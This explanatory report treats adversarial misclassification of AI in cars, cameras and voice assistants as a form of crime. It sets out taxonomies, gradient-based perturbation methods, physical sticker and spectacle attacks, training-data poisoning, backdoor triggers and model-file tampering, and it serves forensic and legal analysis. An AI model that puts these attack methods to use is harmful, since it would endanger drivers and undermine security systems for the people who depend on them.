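# Adversarial misclassification of AI systems in end devices as a form of criminal abuse

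## What the category covers and where it comes from

Adversarial misclassification is the deliberate use of an altered input to make a working AI system give a wrong answer. The offender changes only what the system's sensors pick up, without breaking into the system or changing its software. Road signs are a much-studied example. Many cars have a camera behind the windscreen and software that detects stop signs and speed limits, then displays them to the driver or, in some cars, adjusts the driving. A sticker printed with a specially computed pattern and placed on a stop sign can cause the software to miss the sign, although a driver who looks up will still recognise it.

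The evidence from real cars is mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial product, using printed signs in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the published sticker methods on four car models from best-selling US brands. Of the 30 combinations they tested, 28 had no effect and two worked reliably. Their stickers were meant to hide a sign, which is one of four aims that Jia (2022) distinguishes in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*: making a real sign disappear, making a sign appear where there is none, causing any misreading, and causing one particular misreading.

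This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The car is the *end device*, the product within reach of the user or the public that senses the input and often runs the model itself. A phone, a security camera or a door lock with face recognition can also be an end device. The *inference system* is the part of the product that applies the finished model to each new camera image. The *training system* is everything the manufacturer or a supplier used to make the model: the collected pictures of signs, the learning algorithm and the computers that ran it. The image of the stickered stop sign that reaches the model is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it, although a person would usually still read it correctly. The *perturbation* is the alteration itself, here the printed pattern.

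### Jeong's taxonomy of AI crime

Computer scientists first treated adversarial misclassification as a technical weakness. Several classifications of AI crime appeared in 2020. One of them, in Doowon Jeong's article "Artificial Intelligence Security Threat, Crime, and Forensics" in *IEEE Access*, is organised around the parts of an AI system that an offender might attack. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Systems for Fraud Detection and Forensics* (Rawat, Oki and colleagues, 2023) restates this scheme in a version that first separates crimes that use AI as a tool from crimes that target it.

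The division comes from older thinking about cybercrime, which separates crimes committed with a computer from crimes committed against one. AI is a tool when a fraudster runs a phishing chatbot, clones a relative's voice for a telephone scam or automatically guesses passwords from a victim's birthday and hobbies. It is also a tool in physical crimes committed with drones or hijacked vehicles. AI is a target when the offence damages or impairs its own processing. An AI system consists of a training part and an inference part, so crimes against it are divided into those against training and those against inference.

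| Part of the AI system | Offence | What Rawat and colleagues discuss under it |
|---|---|---|
| Training system | Attack | Poisoning (corrupting the training data), changing data or labels, tampering with the learning algorithm |
| Training system | Theft | Taking the dataset, the learning model or the finished model |
| Inference system | Cracking | The model's parameters, and whether they sit on a server or in the device |

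The last row covers little. Parameters are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine a model's answers, so "cracking" seems to mean gaining access to those numbers. A person who puts a sticker on a stop sign has not cracked anything, yet the restatement has no separate heading for abuse that leaves the inference system intact.

Rawat and colleagues class adversarial examples as attacks on the training system, alongside poisoning, and mention misread road signs there. This does not fit their own definition. Their formula adds to an input the smallest disturbance that changes the answer of a system responding to queries, which involves no training data or retraining. The classification would also lead an investigator to the wrong machine. Rawat and colleagues suggest assessing the damage by looking for adversarial examples in the dataset, leaving samples out and measuring how the model's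 errors change. In the road-sign case, that search would normally find nothing, because the image went through the camera of a car already on the road. The exception is a system that keeps learning from what it receives in use, a possibility they also raise, where an altered input can become a training sample.

The sticker fits better in a classification that sorts attacks by when they happen. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of an AI system into stages so that investigators know where to look for traces. It places poisoning under the acquisition or preparation of data, the secret replacement of a model under deployment, and adversarial attacks under use, the stage at which the system is most exposed to the public. Ordinary break-ins fall outside the category. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* covers interference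 with training, inference, inputs and outputs, but leaves out the theft of a model through a security hole in a network device, because that theft interferes with none of them.

Later writers have mostly kept Jeong's division between AI as a tool and AI as a target. Dhiman and Singh (2025) use it in a legal analysis, *Cybercrime and Computer Forensics in Epoch of Artificial Intelligence in India*. The security company Sophos, in *A double-edged bleeding edge*, uses it to label incidents as "malicious use of AI" or "malicious targeting of AI", and lists adversarial examples under targeting. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) counts adversarial attacks as crimes against AI, but mentions them together with the corruption of training data and gives little help in telling the two apart.

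Some labels sound closer to this division than they are. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026), a paper for the UN crime research institute UNICRI, adopts a typology of cybercrime that covers crimes against, using and in the machine, and adds crimes by the machine. Under crimes against the machine, where an altered stop sign might seem to belong, the paper includes hacking and malware that use AI as a tool.

### Why the end device matters

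The case for giving inference systems their own category is that attackers can reach them relatively easily, because, as Rawat and colleagues point out, they typically sit in end devices. The training system sits with the developer, and the threats they list for it are insiders, infected storage media and long, skilled intrusions into the network. Someone who wants to affect a car or a door camera needs none of these. The offender can buy the same product in a shop and practise on it at home, stand in front of one that belongs to somebody else, or use a road sign to affect a car without going near it.

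Mass production adds to this. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of camera-based sign recognition at 13 of the 15 leading car brands in the United States, and they estimate that the setup of their four-car test represents at least 33.2% of the commercial systems sold there in 2023. A pattern that works on one purchased car may therefore work on a good many others. (It may also work on none, as most of their own tests showed.)

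However, someone who buys a product does not automatically know how its model works. Commercial sign recognition systems are not public, and Wang and colleagues know of no generally effective way to reverse-engineer them. How much a buyer can learn depends partly on where the model runs, and there are two basic arrangements.

In *centralised inference* the model and its parameters stay on a server that the provider controls. The device captures the input, may preprocess it, and sends it to the server, which returns an answer. A face recognition system can work this way, with the camera unit extracting features from the picture and the server identifying the face. Rawat and colleagues consider this arrangement ideal in theory for managing security, but all requests pass through one point, which can become a bottleneck. In *distributed inference* each device holds the parameters and does the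 classifying itself, which suits products that have to react quickly or work without a connection. Rawat and colleagues report that this approach is becoming more popular in practice. Staeves and colleagues note that developers can deploy a model to a server, to end users' devices, or to both.

For someone judging a case, whether the system is distributed or centralised affects what the offender could have obtained. The buyer of a distributed system physically holds the parameters, even if extracting them is difficult, while the buyer of a centralised system receives only answers. The arrangement also affects whether records of the input and the answer might survive on the device, on the server or on both. Adversarial misclassification may be possible in either arrangement, because a camera in a doorway will pass on an altered image whether the system is distributed or centralised.

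### Conflicting meanings of "abuse"

The word "abuse" has several incompatible senses in writing on this subject. The review *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, which covers the "malicious use and abuse of AI", starts from the vulnerabilities of AI models and how malicious actors can abuse them. The altered stop sign is clearly an example of abuse in that sense.

NIST, the US standards institute, used "abuse" in a different sense in its January 2024 taxonomy of attacks on AI, which had four major classes: evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. An abuse attack meant putting false information into a source, such as a web page, that an AI system would absorb. NIST's term for the conduct described here was evasion, which it defined as altering an input after deployment to change how the system responds. Its examples were markings on a stop sign that make a car's software misclassify it as a speed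 limit sign, and confusing lane markings that lead a car off the road.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 edition of the same taxonomy, no longer has an abuse class in its index, though "abuse" remains among the keywords. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images. For predictive AI, it lists evasion and black-box evasion (the variant for attackers who do not know the model's parameters) under "integrity violations". For generative AI, it has a class called "misuse violations", whose only entry is prompt injection, the use of crafted text to make a language model do what its operator has ruled out. In early December 2026, this was still the edition that NIST listed as final, with two correction notes attached.

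In industry, "abuse" can also refer to the criminal's use of AI as a tool. Sophos, for example, uses "service abuse" for malware that calls a commercial language model while it runs. This falls on the opposite side of Jeong's scheme from the stop sign case, where the AI is the target.

The meaning of "abuse" depends on who used the word and when, so both are worth checking. An incident report that uses "abuse attack" in NIST's 2024 sense concerns a doctored web page or document, and an investigator who takes it to mean a doctored sign will start from the wrong facts. "Evasion" is the safer term with security engineers. "Adversarial misclassification" covers the same conduct and also names the result, which a court or a legislator will probably want to know first.

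### The questions a case raises

These taxonomies are not criminal codes, so a label from one of them does not decide a case. An investigator, engineer or lawmaker has five questions to answer, which are best answered in order because the offender's access limits the available methods, the method determines what traces to expect, and the legal assessment depends on all of these.

1. *Was it this kind of interference?* A car can miss a stop sign because of dirt, low sun, a faulty camera or a badly trained model. It can also miss one because somebody poisoned the training data or tampered with the device. Adversarial misclassification requires that a person altered the input on purpose and that the model was otherwise intact.

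2. *What access did the offender have?* Somebody with the model's parameters can compute a perturbation directly. Somebody without them has to work from the system's answers or prepare the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it carries over.

3. *Is the scenario realistic?* Alina Oprea, one of the authors of the NIST taxonomy, remarked in NIST's 2024 announcement that most attacks on AI are "fairly easy to mount". That was a comment on the whole field, and the 28 failures that Wang and colleagues recorded are a warning against applying it to any given product. The test has to concern the actual device under the conditions of the alleged offence, because success against a laboratory model may mean very little on the road.

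4. *What evidence remains?* There may be a physical object, such as the sticker, and there may be stored sensor data, model outputs or logs. Finding them is only part of the work. Staeves and colleagues stress the need to establish what caused the system to take a particular action, since only that link allows anyone to attribute a malicious action by an AI system to a person.

5. *Which law applies?* Gladyshev, in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a set of slides published by the Council of Europe, maps AI crime onto two groups of offences in the Convention on Cybercrime: those against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer data and systems, and those that are computer-related. Gladyshev thinks that some conduct will probably need new offences, and asks which one would deal with a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. In the road-sign case the answer may partly lie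 outside computer law altogether, because the sticker is on a sign that belongs to the highway authority.

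## How an altered input makes a deployed model err

The camera in a car or door lock delivers an image as a list of pixel values, and a classifier assigns that list one label from a fixed set, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 45". An adversarial example is an image whose pixel values have been altered so that the classifier assigns a different label. Researchers have known how to compute such alterations since at least 2013. Attacks that work through a real camera took longer to develop and are less reliable.

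### The formal problem

Write *x* for the original input, *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to it, and *z* for the perturbation, which is a list of the amounts added to each pixel value. The problem is to find the smallest *z* for which

*f*(*x* + *z*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The attack here is *untargeted*, because any change of answer will do. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker first chooses a wrong label *l* and then looks for the smallest *z* for which *f*(*x* + *z*) = *l*. Someone who wants a security camera not to recognise them needs only an untargeted attack, but making a door lock take them for the owner requires a targeted one, which is usually harder.

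Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the targeted problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which named adversarial examples. They sought the smallest change *z* that would make a network assign a chosen label *l* to an image *x*. They also required *x* + *z* to remain a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is generally too hard to find for a neural network, so they minimised the sum of the size of *z* and a penalty for answers other than *l*, adjusting the balance between the two until the label changed. This worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

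Which *z* is smallest depends on how size is measured. Szegedy and colleagues used the Euclidean length of *z* (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Later researchers often use the largest change to any single pixel. They set a limit, ε, on that change and search within it for the most damaging *z*, rather than for the smallest one. The limit is a rough substitute for what a person would fail to notice. Physical attacks mostly limit the altered area instead, for example to the surface of a road sign.

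The definition also assumes that the model classified the unaltered input *x* correctly. If a car would have misread the clean sign anyway, the sticker did not cause the error. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore counted an attack as successful only if the same classifier had read an unaltered sign correctly from the same distance and angle. An investigator who tries to reproduce an incident needs the same control.

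An adversarial perturbation differs from ordinary interference in its precision. In a test on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues distorted the images by about 0.06 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, and the networks classified none of them correctly. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the networks still classified 51% correctly. Therefore, if a model misreads a sign that any driver could read but copes with equally worn signs elsewhere, there is reason to inspect the sign's surface closely. The error is only a hint of tampering, because models also make ordinary mistakes.

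### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks misclassify altered inputs mainly because they behave largely linearly. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class according to whether the total is above or below zero.

Suppose such a classifier has 1,000 inputs, every weight has a size of 0.3 (some positive, some negative), and an image scores 2.0, which counts as "stop sign". The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Together they lower it by 3.0, to −1.0, and the classifier no longer labels the image "stop sign". With only 10 inputs, the same changes would lower the score by 0.03 and the label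 would stay the same.

In general the score moves by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* the number of inputs. The total effect therefore grows with *n*, even though each individual change stays the same size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each, has about 150,000 inputs. This effect depends on the direction of each change. If the attacker in the example moved each input up or down at random, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by only about 0.09.

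Neural networks are not linear as a whole. However, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, so an attacker can treat the network as linear over a small step. The gradient then takes the place of the weights. It lists, for each input value, how fast the model's error grows as that value rises. This gives the gradient-sign formula:

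*z* = ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

*J* is the cost, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. θ stands for the model's parameters, *y* for the correct label and ∇ₓ*J* for the gradient of the cost with respect to the input. "Sign" keeps only the direction, so each pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε. The gradient comes from backpropagation, the same procedure that developers use in training. A developer holds the images fixed and adjusts θ to reduce the cost, while the attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. (Without θ, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from the system's answers or borrow one from a surrogate model.)

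On handwritten digits, this one-step method produced error rates of 99.9% for a simple classifier and 89.4% for a neural network. The changes were fairly large, though people could still read the digits easily. The neural network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%, so a high confidence value in a device's log does not rule out an adversarial example.

A single large step relies on the linear approximation, which may not hold over the whole distance. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes iterative versions that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. The resulting perturbations are finer and, when ε is small, fool the model more often. The attacker can also target a chosen wrong label by taking steps that reduce the loss for that label.

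Possession of software that does all this proves little by itself. Developers use it for adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples with correct labels. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this training cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. According to the online chapter *Adversarial Examples*, the formula for the targeted problem is also almost identical to one for counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have had to change for a model to decide differently.

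### The rival explanation: fragile features

Linearity explains how small changes accumulate, but not why a model relies on details that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that it does so because those details help predict the correct label. The paper defines a *feature* as any quantity that can be computed from the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small worst-case perturbation can reverse that correlation. Training rewards only accuracy, so a model learns useful features whether or not they are robust.

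In their main experiment, they perturbed ordinary training images slightly so that a standard model assigned each one to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", so to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled. They trained a new model on these images and tested it on normal images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for training on the original images and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, they moved each class systematically to another, so that the visible content always suggested the wrong class, and the new model still got 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify normal images.

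This could also explain why a perturbation made for one model can work on another. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn similar fragile features, and a perturbation that exploits those features will then affect both.

The question is not settled. Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite a researcher who constructed some that do not use such features. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) still listed excessive linearity among several competing explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to how the 2019 paper measured usefulness and proposes counting a feature as useful only if it helps under several training methods. The dispute matters less to an individual case than it might seem, because on either account the model is doing what its training made it do.

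### Why digital perturbations often fail in the world

All of these formulas assume that the attacker can set every pixel. With a camera-based product, the attacker would have to alter the image after the camera captures it and before the model receives it. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) observe in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* that attackers often cannot realistically get this access. Gaining it would usually mean breaking into the device, which falls outside the category. A service that accepts uploaded pictures is an exception.

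An attacker who cannot change the digital image directly has to alter the object and let the camera photograph it. Eykholt and colleagues list several obstacles. The distance and angle change continuously as a car approaches a sign. Light and weather vary, and the lens may be dirty. The attacker controls the sign but not the background behind it. The camera's resolution may be too low to register a faint pattern, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour.

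Printing alone can be enough to ruin the attack. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, a study of face recognition, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) computed perturbations over whole faces that changed each pixel by an average of 1.7 levels and fooled the model every time in digital form. Printing a perturbation and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, about thirteen times the size of the perturbation.

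### Averaging over conditions, and the visible patch

The remedy is to include the disturbances in the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their version *expectation over transformation*. Instead of asking for a perturbation that works on one image, the attacker asks for one that works on average over a range of conditions:

maximise E[log *P*(*l* | *t*(*x* + *z*))] − λ · E[*d*(*t*(*x* + *z*), *t*(*x*))]

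Here *t* is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of light or added camera noise, and E is the average over all of them. The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen wrong label *l*. The second penalises the visible difference *d* between the altered and the original object, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At every step the computer draws a fresh sample of transformations, calculates the gradient for each and adjusts the altered object using the average gradient.

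Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with an altered surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. A standard image classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in two. A baseball altered to be classified as an espresso was labeled as one in 59% of photographs. The researchers had access to the classifier's parameters in both tests.

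Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of conditions, which makes it more visible. Confining the perturbation to part of an object also requires larger changes, as the linear example shows. If the attacker controls only 65 of the 1,000 inputs, each of them has to move by more than 0.1 to flip the answer, compared with less than 0.01 when the attacker controls all 1,000.

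Attackers who cannot hide a perturbation can instead make it small and conspicuous. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) had shown that adding a single faint pattern to almost any photograph would make a network misclassify it with high probability. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes how Brown and colleagues applied this idea to a physical object in 2017. They designed a small printed patch that caused a classifier to label whatever lay beside it as a toaster, and optimised it over random positions and transformations so that it did not depend on one particular scene. Bystanders can see such a patch but have no reason to think that it does anything.

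### Early physical demonstrations

The first experiment, by Kurakin and colleagues in 2016, used no such averaging. They printed ordinary and adversarial images on office paper, photographed the sheets with a phone held roughly straight on in normal indoor light, and gave the cropped photographs to a standard image classifier whose parameters they knew. Each test used 102 images. With the one-step method at the strongest setting they printed, the classifier got 36.4% of the adversarial photographs right, against 79.8% of the clean ones. It got 36.3% of the original adversarial files right, so printing and photographing the images hardly weakened the attack.

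The finer, iterated perturbations lost much more of their effect when printed and photographed. One targeted variant cut the classifier's accuracy to 1% on the image files but only to 60% on the photographs. It was the most effective method on the files and the least effective on the photographs, presumably because it depended on details that did not survive printing. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reserves the term "physically realizable" for examples that still work in three dimensions from various viewpoints. These flat sheets, photographed from the front, fall short of that standard.

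Sharif and colleagues made a perturbation that a person can wear. They computed colour patterns for the front of a pair of spectacle frames, printed them on glossy paper for about 22 cents and glued them to real frames. They used several dozen photographs of each wearer so that the pattern would not depend on one pose, and they favoured smooth areas and printable colours. Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two face recognition models. One model could recognise 10 people and the other 143, including the three wearers. Both identified all three correctly without the frames. The researchers had trained these models from a published network and knew all the parameters.

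The researchers tested *dodging*, where any wrong identity counts as a success, and *impersonation* of one randomly chosen person. The table gives the share of images in which each attempt succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the model's confidence also exceeded a threshold, such as one an operator might set to keep strangers out.

| Model | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
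|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was easy. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom, and in two of the six pairings a threshold prevented it altogether. Against the smaller model, wearer C also needed larger frames, which covered 10% of the image instead of about 6%. The test conditions favoured the attack, since wearers kept a neutral expression at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. An office entrance may offer similar conditions, but a street is much less controlled.

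Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs because the conditions there are harder to control. They computed their perturbations from simulated changes and real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, and confined them to areas that looked like graffiti. In a stationary test, they photographed a stop sign with black and white stickers from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit every time. When the stickers formed words, it did so 67% of the time. They then drove towards the sign with a phone camera mounted on the car and checked every tenth frame of the video. The classifier labelled the sign a speed limit in 84.8% of those frames, and a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, did so in 87.5%.

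These famous figures are easy to misread. The researchers tested two classifiers they had built themselves, not a car's own recognition system, and the one with the higher success rate in the stationary test could recognize only 17 types of sign. In the driving test, the car never exceeded 20 mph and the track was straight. The researchers also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign was neatly framed. When they cropped less carefully, the targeted success rate fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other, although both still misclassified the sign in at least 90% of cases.

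### What later work found

The cropping mattered a good deal. A classifier names an object that has already been found and framed, while a *detector* has to find the objects in the whole scene, as a car must. *Adversarial camera stickers* reports that Lu and colleagues tried the road-sign stickers on the leading detectors of the time and found that they did not work. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. Both results can be right, since stickers computed for one kind of model need not affect another.

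Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, reported spectacle frames that outperformed earlier ones at dodging recognition and impersonating others. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes an attack that places a dotted sticker on the camera and leaves the sign or face unaltered. This is a borderline case for this category because the offender tampers with the device but not the model. Kalidasu and Ganapathy cut an open-source number-plate reader's accuracy by 60% under the best conditions, but obtained the false number they wanted only 18% of the time.

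Simulations tend to overstate how well an attack would work in the physical world. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), which proposes changing the signs themselves as a defence, compared several patch and sticker attacks digitally and found an arrangement of multiple stickers the most effective. The paper notes that errors in making and photographing real stickers would probably weaken the attacks, so the models would likely be more accurate against physical stickers than they were in these tests.

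### Sound

The same mathematics applies to a voice assistant. The input *x* is a series of sound measurements instead of pixels, and the loudspeaker, room echo and microphone replace the printer, daylight and lens. Kurakin and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment by Carlini and others, who produced noises that mobile phones recognised as voice commands but people could not understand. A listener would have noticed those noises, whereas an adversarial example in the strict sense would sound harmless, like a song, and still contain a command that the phone carries out. In 2018 Carlini hid commands in recordings of speech, and DeepSpeech, Mozilla's speech recognition model, recognised them.

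## Telling it apart from attacks on training and other interference

An error such as a misread sign can look the same whatever caused it. The attack most similar to adversarial misclassification is *poisoning*, which corrupts the training data or the learning process.

An offender can poison a model by adding harmful samples to its training data or by changing the labels on existing samples. Someone with access to a set of road sign training images might relabel some stop signs as speed limits, and the model would learn the wrong labels. Rawat and colleagues also describe *logic corruption*, in which the offender interferes with the learning algorithm. All of these attacks change the model that the manufacturer ships.

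### The comparison point by point

| Question | Adversarial misclassification | Attack on training |
|---|---|---|
| When does it happen? | While the finished product is in use | Before release, or when the model learns again |
| What does the offender change? | An input, such as a sign, a face or a sound | The data, labels or algorithm, and through them the model |
| What access does it take? | A place within reach of the sensor, and a way to work out the alteration | A way into the training data, the code or a supplier |
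| Who is affected? | Devices that sense the altered object | Every device that runs the faulty model |
| How long does it last? | As long as the altered object is in view | Until the manufacturer replaces or repairs the model |
| What repairs it? | Removing the object, then making the model less susceptible | Cleaning the data and retraining, or repairing the model |

NIST (2025) makes the same distinction based on what the attacker controls. Evasion requires control of the inputs to a deployed model, while poisoning requires control of training data, model parameters or source code.

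It is less clear how hard that control is to get. In NIST's 2024 announcement, Alina Oprea said that an attacker could poison a model by controlling a few dozen training samples, a tiny part of the whole set. But the 2025 taxonomy calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. Both can be true, since a few dozen samples may be enough to poison a model, but the offender still has to get them into the right collection and past the developer's checks.

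The row on who is affected also needs qualifying. *Availability poisoning* makes a model worse at everything, and developers can usually see this in their routine performance figures. *Targeted poisoning* causes errors on only a few chosen inputs, so most owners will never notice it, even though every copy of the product has the fault. An altered input can also affect more than one device. A sticker on a public sign may mislead every passing car with a susceptible model, while patterned spectacle frames affect only the cameras the wearer faces.

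Removing the sticker ends the incident, but the offender can print another. A lasting repair requires changing the model, for example through adversarial training, which NIST says usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. After poisoning, the developer has to find and remove the bad samples and retrain the model. NIST describes *poison forensics*, which traces an error in use back to the training samples that caused it. Developers can also try to repair the finished model with further training on clean data, although some hidden faults survive this.

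### How the literature blurs the line

Rawat and colleagues class misread road signs as attacks on training, along with a picture of a panda that an AI system classifies as a gibbon after someone adds barely visible noise. The picture comes from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, who altered the input to a classifier that had already been trained. The panda is a case of adversarial misclassification by every row of the table.

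Loose terminology makes this mistake easier. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses "adversarial example" both for a malicious file altered to get past a detector and for a tampered sample hidden in a training set. It also uses clearer terms, *causative* for attacks that influence training and *exploratory* for those that do not. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists adversarial examples only under inference and data poisoning only under training.

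An adversarial example can also be an attack on training in the exceptional case where a system keeps learning during use. Suppose a door lock with face recognition uses every picture it accepts to update its record of the owner. An intruder who gets in once by wearing patterned glasses has caused a misclassification. If the resulting update leads the lock to admit the intruder later without the glasses, the picture has also poisoned the model.

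The real poisoning incidents that NIST lists all involved systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family so that VirusTotal, a malware analysis service, would misclassify the family.

Learning on the device may be uncommon. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files and related items from Apple products. Only 11, all copies of three models, had the setting that allows retraining on the device. A manufacturer can also collect inputs from its products and retrain centrally, so an investigator has to ask about both kinds of retraining.

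Attackers can also use adversarial perturbations to prepare poisoned data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a method that perturbs training images to make their real content harder to learn, then adds a small mark for the model to learn instead. The labels remain correct, so a person checking the dataset may see nothing wrong.

### Backdoors

A mark of this kind is the trigger for a *backdoor*, a hidden fault that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) shows the best-known example, a poisoned model from 2017 that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign has a yellow square on it. To a bystander, the marked sign looks just like the stickered signs that Eykholt and colleagues used against models with sound training data.

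A backdoor differs in that it takes two acts, one to plant it and one to trigger it. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs the system receives in use. The two acts may be years apart, and different people may commit them. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Kolter, 2020) presents a method for finding new triggers for a poisoned model without knowing the original one. The person who triggers the backdoor, for example by holding up a yellow square, may therefore have had no part in the poisoning.

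Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal a backdoor because, as *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) points out, a successful one leaves accuracy on clean inputs intact. A better test is to present an input with the suspicious pattern to a model of the same design trained on data known to be clean. If that model makes the same error, poisoning is not needed to explain the incident. If it classifies the input correctly, the result is ambiguous, because a perturbation computed for one model often fails on another. The strongest evidence of poisoning would be training samples that carry the same pattern and the wrong label that the device gave.

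Even a simple pattern that reliably produces one answer does not prove that the training data was poisoned. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes "natural backdoors", which occur without anyone tampering with the data. For example, a small alteration to a picture of something else can make a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, answer "tennis ball".

Some backdoors do not come from training. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices, describes DeepPayload, which takes apart the model in a finished app, adds a branch that detects the trigger, and puts the model back together. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) deals with models that learn from labelled examples supplied with each question. An attacker who alters some of those examples can plant a backdoor without changing the model's parameters, so checking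 the model file would not reveal it.

### Stolen and altered model files

Copying a model file gives the offender its parameters and can be a step towards adversarial misclassification, but it is a separate act that leaves the device's outputs unchanged. If the offender replaces or edits the file, the outputs change, and the device may then err on ordinary inputs. Huang and colleagues distinguish an *input-level* attacker, who leaves the model as it is, from a *model-level* attacker, who works on the file and need not control what the device senses.

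Very small edits to a model can change its answers. Agyemang and colleagues disabled the protections on a virtual iPhone and changed 16 bytes in a model that helps decide how the phone presents suggestions. The model's answer changed for seven of eight test inputs, and the eighth became a tie. They found nothing that checked the parameters while the phone was running. The main obstacle was the read-only system volume, which an attacker can make writable only with deep control of the device. Restarting the phone restored the original answers, so an investigator who restarts a suspect device may destroy the evidence.

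The usual check is to compare the *hash* of the installed file with that of the manufacturer's release. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the file. If they differ, the cause may still be innocent. Agyemang and colleagues note that legitimate personalisation, where the device retrains a model for its owner, looks the same as tampering in the file. If the file can't be accessed, there may be other ways to detect a change. *Michscan* (2025), for example, compares a device's power consumption with a profile recorded before deployment.

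Even if the model file matches the original, other parts of the software may have been altered. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on Android apps that inserts code into the step that resizes, rotates or recolours each picture before the model receives it. They classify this as an adversarial attack because the model stays intact, but it falls outside this report's definition because the offender has changed the product's software. An examination should therefore check the hashes of the whole application.

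Huang and colleagues argue that model-level attacks are often more practical than input-level ones, because a phone's owner normally chooses what to point its camera at. This argument is much weaker for a car or a door camera, which has to process whatever strangers put in front of it.

### Blinded sensors and covered plates

Shining a bright light into a camera or spraying paint over its lens prevents it from supplying a usable picture, rather than causing the model to misclassify one. A person looking at the recording could not read the sign either. NIST distinguishes an *integrity violation*, which makes a system produce the answer that the attacker wants, from an *availability breakdown*, which denies people timely and reliable use of the system. Blinding a camera resembles an availability breakdown, although NIST's own examples are poisoning and inputs that waste energy and computing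 time.

The line is less clear when the offender feeds a sensor false signals. Some attacks on self-driving cars make a laser distance sensor register objects that are not there. The model may then classify the measurements correctly, in which case the deception is in the measurements themselves.

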